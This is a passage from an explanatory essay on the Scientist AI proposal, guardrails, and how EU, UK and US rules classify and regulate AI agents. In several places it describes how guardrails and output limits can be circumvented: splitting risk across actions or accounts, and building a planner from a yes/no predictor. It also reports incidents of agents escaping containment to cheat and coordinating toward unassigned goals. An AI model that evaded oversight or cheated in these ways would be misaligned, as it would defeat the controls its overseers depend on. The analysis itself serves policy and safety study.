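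Each question should also have exactly one correct probability, because a system with several equally correct answers could pick the one with the effects it liked. This fails when a question assumes something impossible. The probability of Y given X is

```
P(Y given X) = P(X and Y) / P(X)
```

and if P(X) is zero, this becomes 0/0 and any answer fits. Bengio and colleagues would therefore reject questions with contradictory or extremely improbable assumptions. Predictions can also affect what they predict, as when a published forecast changes an election. To avoid this, a user can ask what would happen if nobody ever saw the answer. Finite computing power means that a real predictor will only approximate the correct probabilities, so these arguments describe an ideal that training should approach.

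None of this prevents somebody from putting the predictor in a loop. For that, Bengio and colleagues propose a guardrail, in which a second copy of Scientist AI estimates whether a question or answer would lead to harm and blocks it if the probability is above a threshold. A long run is a difficult case for such a threshold. If the limit is 1% per action, and an agent takes 100 actions that each carry an independent 0.9% risk, every action passes, but the chance of at least one harmful result is

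```
1 − 0.991^100 = 0.595
```

or about 60%. The guardrail could consider the plan as a whole, and the proposal does call for estimates of long-term harm. In a loop like the one that booked the hotel, though, the later actions don't exist yet when the guardrail approves the first. It would need a record of earlier approvals, and a user might divide the work between several accounts. Bengio and colleagues say themselves that technical measures won't be enough without security, laws and treaties.

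Yoshua Bengio, the lead author, launched an organisation called LawZero in Montreal in June 2025 to build an AI of this sort, with $40 million from philanthropists, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (2026). Digital Journal's *Yoshua Bengio's answer to AI you can't govern is another AI* (2026) reports that LawZero has since produced a formal safety case (an organised argument that a system is safe) for a non-agentic AI that would monitor other models and block their actions. Bengio's *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (September 2026) describes recent incidents in which agents escaped containment to cheat on their tasks and coordinated towards goals nobody had given them. These incidents are evidence that agents can be dangerous, which makes the need for some such check easier to argue, but they don't show whether a predictor can be kept free of goals.

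A guardrail of this kind is part of a larger system that acts, so the designers of Scientist AI evidently accept that it may be connected to an agent. The original proposal even suggests that a Scientist AI turned into an agent, with its guardrails attached, might be a good starting point for building safer agents.

### No goals, no actions and no larger agent

"It's only a tool" can mean that a system has no goals of its own, that it can't act on the world, or that nobody will use it within a larger agent. Any one of these can be true without the others, and each requires a different kind of protection.

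Varied requests do little to weaken the claim that a system has no goals of its own. The Lisbon loop had a goal, but the predictor would have answered questions about missing the flight just as readily. Varied requests do make the claim harder to test. A tester may see no sign of a hidden goal in a million answers, but the next question may be of a new kind. Limits on tools and permissions don't help test the claim, since a system may have a goal but lack the means to pursue it. Evidence for the claim has to come mainly from how developers train the system and from examining how it works inside.

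Limits on tools and permissions give much better support to the claim that a system can't act on the world, because no prompt can add a function to the harness. The developer still has to look for indirect routes, since even a search sends its search terms to another computer. Bengio and colleagues note that an AI confined to an isolated computer can still affect the world through its operators, so a user who carries out its instructions restores much of the ability to act that the developer removed. Even a developer who ensures that a system can't act directly therefore can't ensure that it has no effect on the world if people read its answers.

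Free-form requests most undermine the claim that nobody will use a system within a larger agent. That claim depends on what other people build, so no limit on the system's input can make it strictly true. Even a weather service that accepts only a city and a date is part of a chat assistant whenever the assistant calls it. But a forecast contributes very little to planning a weekend, and the restricted input ensures that the service can't do the planning, because the assistant can't ask it what to do next.

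Restricting only the output is much less effective. Suppose a predictor accepts any question but answers only yes or no. A program can still use it to find the best of 1,000 possible actions by checking whether the best one is among the first 500, then halving the remaining candidates with each further question. Ten questions are enough, because 2^10 is 1,024, so a 20-step plan with 1,000 options at each step takes 200 questions. An owner who runs the predictor on its own computers can look for such patterns and cut off the user, but can't do that for a copy that somebody else runs.

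Scientist AI is meant to estimate the probability of any answer to any question, so limiting it to one subject, as the weather service is limited, would defeat its purpose. A version that accepted only questions about how proteins fold, for example, would be much harder to use as a general planner. Bengio and colleagues suggest training narrow versions for particular sciences, and think these might be enough for much research for now.

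## Rules that must classify a system before it is used

Regulators and buyers have to decide which rules a finished system must meet, and they usually have to do so before anyone uses it. Under the European Union's AI Act, for example, a company has to work out whether its system is high-risk before putting it on the market.

A behaviour-based definition doesn't help classify a system before it is used, because there are no runs to examine and the provider of a system that takes unstructured prompts can't predict what the runs will be. Waiting a few months to collect logs might allow some of the harm that the rules exist to prevent.

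Laws can avoid this problem by classifying something other than typical behaviour, such as the product a system belongs to, the purpose its provider intends, the mode it is in at a given moment, or each action it takes. An invented example helps to compare these methods. A company wants to sell an assistant that answers questions about the weather and can also pay bills from the user's bank account. Users type both kinds of request into the same text box and can combine them, as in "If it's going to freeze tonight, top up my heating account by €50."

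### Product and intended purpose in the EU's AI Act

The AI Act has no category for agents. In *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, the European Commission explains that "AI agent" has no legal definition and that people use the term for different things. It considers the Act's definitions of an AI system and a general-purpose AI model enough to cover agents. The Act defines an AI system, in short, as a machine-based system "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" that infers from its input how to generate outputs that "can influence physical or virtual environments".

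The payment assistant meets this definition before anyone uses it, because the wording concerns its design and what its outputs can do. A version without the payment function would also meet it. The definition distinguishes AI from ordinary software but not agents from other AI, so the Act uses risk categories to decide which systems need the strictest rules.

Some duties apply in any case. Since August 2026, transparency rules have covered systems that their providers intend to interact with people or generate content, including the assistant even when it only talks about rain. The Commission also notes that an underlying model's autonomy and tool use can determine whether it counts as posing "systemic risk", a status that brings further obligations.

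#### Regulated products

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describe two routes to high-risk status. One covers AI systems that are themselves products under certain EU safety laws, or that their providers intend as safety components of such products, if the product needs an assessment by an outside body.

Suppose a system checks the wind speed at a ski resort and stops the cable car when the wind is too strong. If the provider intended the system as a safety component and the cable car needs an outside assessment, the system is high-risk, even though each run is a single lookup followed, if needed, by a stop signal. The payment assistant isn't part of such a product, so this route doesn't apply to it, however many steps the assistant takes.

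#### Intended uses

The other route depends on the system's intended purpose. The Act lists high-risk uses in eight areas, including employment, education, law enforcement and access to essential services. The intended purpose is the use that the provider specifies in its instructions, sales materials, public statements and technical documentation, so it is documented before anyone uses the system.

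Paying bills isn't a listed use, but assessing a person's creditworthiness is. If the assistant only spends money already in the account, it isn't high-risk on this ground. It would become high-risk if the company added a feature that judges whether to lend the user €50 when a heating payment would overdraw the account, because the draft counts payment services as essential, including those that offer a temporary overdraft to support a transaction. The classification would apply even while the assistant was answering a question about rain. A feature that assessed people only for travel loans wouldn't make the assistant high-risk, because the draft doesn't treat those loans as essential, but the provider would have to show that it intended no other use.

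General-purpose systems are harder to keep out of the high-risk category. If a provider presents a system as broadly useful and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the European Commission would treat those uses as part of the system's intended purpose, particularly where they are feasible and reasonably foreseeable. Excluding them in the terms of service isn't enough if the advertising suggests otherwise. For example, if the company sold its assistant as one that "handles anything to do with money", the assistant could be high-risk because a landlord might use it to score applicants for a flat, even if no landlord ever did.

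This is a little like calling a system an agent if it acts as one on some possible request, except that the provider's description largely determines which requests count. The classification therefore doesn't change with users' habits, but it may include a great many systems. The law firm Hogan Lovells calls the Commission's reading a "very significant expansion" that could bring chatbots and agentic systems under the high-risk rules. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation. The newsletter issue *Draft high risk guidelines* (EU AI Regulation Decoded, 2026) reported that the Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of 2026.

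Requiring a person to approve each action doesn't, by itself, take a system out of the high-risk category. The European Commission reasons that human involvement doesn't change the system's purpose. It can, however, help a provider show that the system does only narrow or preparatory work, which may qualify for an exemption. Providers can't avoid the rules by dividing a system into parts. If one agent collected bank records, another scored them and a third offered an overdraft, all three would count as a single system under the Commission's draft, because their linked actions serve a high-risk purpose.

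The high-risk duties don't apply yet. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, the rules for listed uses start on 2 December 2027 and those for regulated products on 2 August 2028. A 2026 amendment postponed the start dates from August 2026 and August 2027, partly because the technical standards that providers need were late.

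#### When a system chooses its own steps

Osmond and Jego (2026) compare eleven official and private definitions of agentic AI in *Mind the Gap* and consider the Act's reliance on intended purpose a fundamental flaw. They argue that an agent generates its steps as it works, so its developer can't foresee them and nobody can certify them in advance.

This objection is stronger against testing than against classification. The company can't list every way its assistant might pay a heating bill, so it is hard to show that they are all safe. But it doesn't need that list to know whether it is selling a credit check.

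Osmond and Jego also argue that the Act separates a system's provider too rigidly from its deployer, the organisation that uses it, and has no clear framework for a deployer who puts a model in a loop and connects it to a database. Article 25 covers part of this, since a business that changes a system's intended purpose in a way that makes the system high-risk may take on the provider's duties.

Users can request different things from a system without changing the system itself. The law firm Bristows, drawing on a 2026 paper by Adam and colleagues, notes that if the provider foresaw and tested a system's choice among documented tools, that choice is unlikely to count as a "substantial modification", which can require a new assessment. The assistant can therefore switch between forecasts and payments without a new assessment. Unexpected changes, such as a new way of using tools that happens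 to bypass human oversight, are harder to classify. Bristows recommends keeping dated records of an agent's tools, memory and permissions, because without them nobody may be able to tell foreseen changes from unexpected ones.

### Liability that changes while the car drives itself

A car that can drive itself for part of a journey raises a similar problem, because it has a human driver only some of the time. The United Kingdom's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* addresses this with one test of what the car can do, applied before anyone uses it, and another of which mode it was in, applied when something goes wrong.

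A vehicle must pass a "self-driving test" before it is used. It must be designed or adapted to travel autonomously using a particular feature, and it must be able to do so safely and legally. A vehicle travels autonomously if its equipment controls it and nobody is monitoring it or its surroundings in order to intervene immediately.

The result can differ between locations and circumstances, so a car might pass for motorways in dry weather and fail for city streets in snow. This resembles a definition that classifies a system together with a request. The government's authorisation must then specify where and in what circumstances the car passed. It must also specify how each feature switches on and off, clearly enough to tell which feature is on at any moment.

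During the journey, liability depends on whether the feature is on. A "user-in-charge" is a person in the car who could take control but isn't doing so while the feature drives. Under the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, that person generally commits no offence through how the car drives. This protection can continue after they take over. If the car steers into a dangerous position and the person takes control a second too late to avoid a collision, they aren't liable for an offence caused by what the car did, unless they then drive below the standard of a careful driver.

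The car may also signal that the person must take over. The person then has a set period to do so, and the protection normally ends when that period ends. The protection never covers unpaid tolls. Anyone who relies on it in court must prove that they were the user-in-charge at the time. The company designated for the vehicle, the authorised self-driving entity, has general responsibility for ensuring that the car continues to pass the test.

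This part of the scheme is not yet in operation. The government can't authorise a vehicle until Parliament approves a statement of safety principles. The statement was still a draft in September 2026, when the transport technology association ITS UK responded to a consultation on it.

Interface's *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a policy brief from a European think tank, proposes five levels of autonomy for AI agents. Agents at the lower levels perform narrow tasks under close supervision, while those at the highest decide how to pursue open-ended goals with very little human intervention. Liability would move from users towards developers as users lose control.

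The levels don't entirely avoid the problem with unstructured prompts. The payment assistant does a narrow task when it looks up the weather and a broader one when a user writes "sort out my bills". A court could assess what level the assistant had in the run that caused the damage, but a provider buying insurance would need to know the level beforehand.

Interface acknowledges that the comparison is limited because driving is a narrower activity than the range of tasks a user might request, AI agents have no equivalent authorisation system, and there is little evidence yet on how well the car rules work. If less control always meant less liability, people might also use highly autonomous agents carelessly, expecting somebody else to pay, so Interface wants both users and developers to keep some responsibility.

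The assistant also has no switch between the two modes. A driver has to turn the self-driving feature on, whereas the one-sentence request about frost moves the assistant from a lookup to a payment. The provider could add a payment mode that the user has to turn on, with a limit such as €100 a day. The log would then record who had allowed what, much as a car's would. But users who left the mode on permanently would gain little from the distinction, and the provider would probably hold the log they needed to prove their case.

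### Rules that apply to each action

Another method attaches duties to individual actions. Bristows argues that this already happens, because an agent's legal obligations depend on what it can do. An agent that handles personal data comes under the EU's data protection law, for instance, and one that publishes posts may come under the Digital Services Act. Adding a tool may therefore bring in another set of rules.

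The firm advises providers to keep a list of the external actions an agent can take and the people those actions can affect. It also suggests checking riskier actions more closely. Routine actions would need only a log entry, more significant ones would need a named person's approval, and the most serious or irreversible ones would need explicit sign-off or be blocked.

An advantage of this approach for the payment assistant is that the number of steps doesn't matter. The frost request takes only two tool calls, a forecast and a payment, but a rule about payments applies to that payment just as it would to one made after an hour-long search.

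The provider can write the inventory before the first request because it knows which functions it has connected. The inventory is less informative when one of those functions is a web browser, because "can use websites" includes buying a car. The provider could restrict the browser to certain sites or have the harness stop at payment pages, though the harness might fail to detect some of them.

Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act, a bill in the United States, combines a definition of agents with rules about actions. According to The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* (2026), it would cover consumer programs that use an AI model to plan, act and use tools autonomously, "rather than just responding to a single prompt". These agents would need documented authorisation from the user, limited in scope and revocable at any time, and would have to keep records of their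 actions.

The contrast with a single prompt is awkward because the payment assistant can plan and act in response to one prompt. If the definition covers any program that can do this, the provider knows in advance that it has to build in authorisation and record-keeping. If it covers a program only while it is planning and acting, answering weather questions falls outside the definition, but the provider still has to prepare for both uses.

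### What official definitions of agentic AI describe

Official bodies have written definitions for several purposes, and not all of them were trying to identify agents. The table compares wording that Osmond and Jego quote or summarise:

| Body and date | Wording | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| NIST, the US standards institute (2023) | An AI system "can, for a given set of objectives, generate outputs" | What any AI system can do |
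| OECD (2024) | An AI system "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" | What any AI system does |
| New Zealand's business ministry (July 2025) | Agentic AI can "autonomously perform tasks on behalf of a user or another system" | What it can do |
| New South Wales government (October 2025) | An agent "identifies tasks to achieve a goal, makes decisions, acts" and adapts | What it does |
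| UK Information Commissioner's Office (2026) | Agentic AI "integrates large language models with other tools" and is capable of planning and acting | Its parts and what it can do |
| European Data Protection Supervisor (2026) | Agentic AI coordinates several agents to reach larger goals | What it does and how it is built |

The NIST and OECD definitions apply to the assistant on every request because they describe AI systems in general. New Zealand's definition also gives a single answer, if someone tests what the assistant can do. Read literally, the New South Wales wording covers the assistant when it sorts out a month of bills but not when it looks up tomorrow's temperature. The same guidance elsewhere describes agents by what they can do, so the difference may be unintended.

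The 2020 edition of Singapore's framework, from the country's data protection commission, has a "human-out-of-the-loop" category for cases with "no human oversight over the execution of decisions". The assistant would be in that category when it pays without asking, but not if the user had to approve the payment.

Osmond and Jego find four recurring errors in the definitions they compare. Some definitions use human terms such as "reason" and "decide" for software that predicts text. Some require several cooperating agents, although one model with access to a bank account can do a lot of damage. Others treat autonomy as a matter of degree, but they think the important change is the structural one from a single model call to a loop that acts through tools. And some describe agents as learning over time, although the model itself usually doesn't change.

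The point about cooperating agents is the most useful for a regulator. Under the European Data Protection Supervisor's definition, the payment assistant wouldn't count as agentic AI if it ran on one model, but might if the provider assigned payments and forecasts to separate agents, even though it could spend the same amount of money either way.

Their objection to degrees of autonomy is weaker, because how often a system with a loop asks for approval still matters to someone whose money is at stake. Their proposed definition, a system that pursues goals by "perceiving context, planning, and executing multi-step actions", mostly describes behaviour, and does so in the human vocabulary they criticise. The survey relies on a 2023 framework for NIST and a 2020 framework for Singapore, so it is less surprising that neither fits current agents well.

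They want regulators to examine instead the instructions, tool permissions, isolation from other software and orchestration code that shape what a system can do. An inspector can check a €100 payment limit before sale because the harness can enforce it. An instruction telling the model to be careful with money is much weaker evidence, because the model may not follow it.

*Lost in Definition*, from the US think tank CSIS, focuses more on buyers, especially in defence. If a government asks for "agentic capabilities" without specifying them, one supplier might offer a basic chatbot and another a system that acts on its own, and both could claim to meet the request. Suppliers can exaggerate simple automation by calling it an agent, or avoid scrutiny by calling a powerful system an assistant. Testers then don't know which tests to apply. These risks are plausible, though the examples are largely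 hypothetical.

CSIS proposes that suppliers state where a system fits into an organisation's work, what it can start without approval and who is responsible when it acts. A buyer of the payment assistant would want to know whether it can pay a new supplier on its own and which employee is responsible if it makes a mistake. The buyer decides this when setting up the system, so the answers are known before the first request. But they apply only to that installation, so another customer with the same product might need a different classification.

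### What each method requires of the payment assistant

The company's duties would differ considerably depending on the method:

| Method | Before sale | When a user asks about the weather | When the assistant makes a payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | Check whether it is a safety component or a regulated product that needs outside assessment | No change in classification | No change in classification |
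| Intended purpose | Describe its uses consistently and compare them with the Act's list | No change in classification | No change in classification |
| Mode of operation | Have a payment mode authorised, with limits and a clear switch | The mode can stay off, and the user remains responsible | With the mode on, the provider takes on more responsibility |
| Action taken | List its functions and set a rule for each | Log the lookup | Check the user's authorisation, seek approval if necessary and keep a record |

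The product and intended-purpose rows describe the AI Act. The mode row is an analogy with the car rules, since no such authorisation scheme exists for assistants. The action row combines Bristows' advice with the duties in Warner's bill.

Suppose a user asks the assistant to top up the heating account by €50 and it pays €500. Under the AI Act's high-risk rules, the error doesn't change the assistant's classification, because paying bills still isn't a listed use. A rule based on mode would help decide who bears the loss, if the log records whether the payment mode was on. A rule based on actions could have prevented the error, because the harness could compare the amount with the user's authorisation before paying.

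The action rule is much less useful if the company adds its overdraft feature. Every loan might be within the permitted limit and fully recorded, while the assistant refuses people in certain neighbourhoods too often. Assessing the whole system is more likely to reveal that pattern than checking each payment, so it makes sense for the AI Act to require such an assessment before sale.

### Whether the law needs a category of agent

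The case against a legal category for agents is that existing rules already cover them and the label adds little. The European Commission takes roughly this position, though it calls its thinking preliminary and may consider further strategies for agents. Bristows similarly regards classification as the easy part of compliance. In work that The Regulatory Review summarises, Maarten Herbosch argues that the law on compensation for harm needs only targeted refinements, and Deven Desai and Mark Riedl think computer science can address most of the legal concerns better than new rules modelled on human agents could.

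Companies could also exploit the boundary of a legal category. If the law defined agents as systems that take at least three steps, a provider could combine a search, a booking and a payment into one function and stay below the threshold. A definition based on what a system can do would be harder to evade but would cover nearly every modern assistant.

Supporters of a category can reply that some problems don't show up in any single action. The Regulatory Review describes a shopping agent configured by its developer to favour shops that share revenue with the developer. Each purchase looks normal in the log, and the user never sees the instructions behind it. Christina Lee calls developers with such hidden influence "shadow principals" and argues that agency law, which governs people who act for others, does not clearly account for them. Lee proposes adapting duties such as loyalty to cover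 them.

Consumer law has a related gap. Christoph Busch points out that EU disclosure rules assume a person evaluates product information before buying, which may not happen when an agent chooses. Lawmakers could amend each of these laws separately, but a shared category would make it easier to apply the same duties across all of them. Interface adds that if the law distinguished levels of autonomy, developers would have more reason to build in approvals and ways for users to intervene.

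These arguments mostly support a category for systems that can do particular things on someone's behalf, such as buying or signing, rather than a category for agents in general. It would still include many assistants that rarely do those things. How much that matters depends on the duty the rules impose. A duty to record purchases adds almost no work when users only ask about the weather, but a provider would pay the same for an outside assessment even if no one used the system to buy anything.
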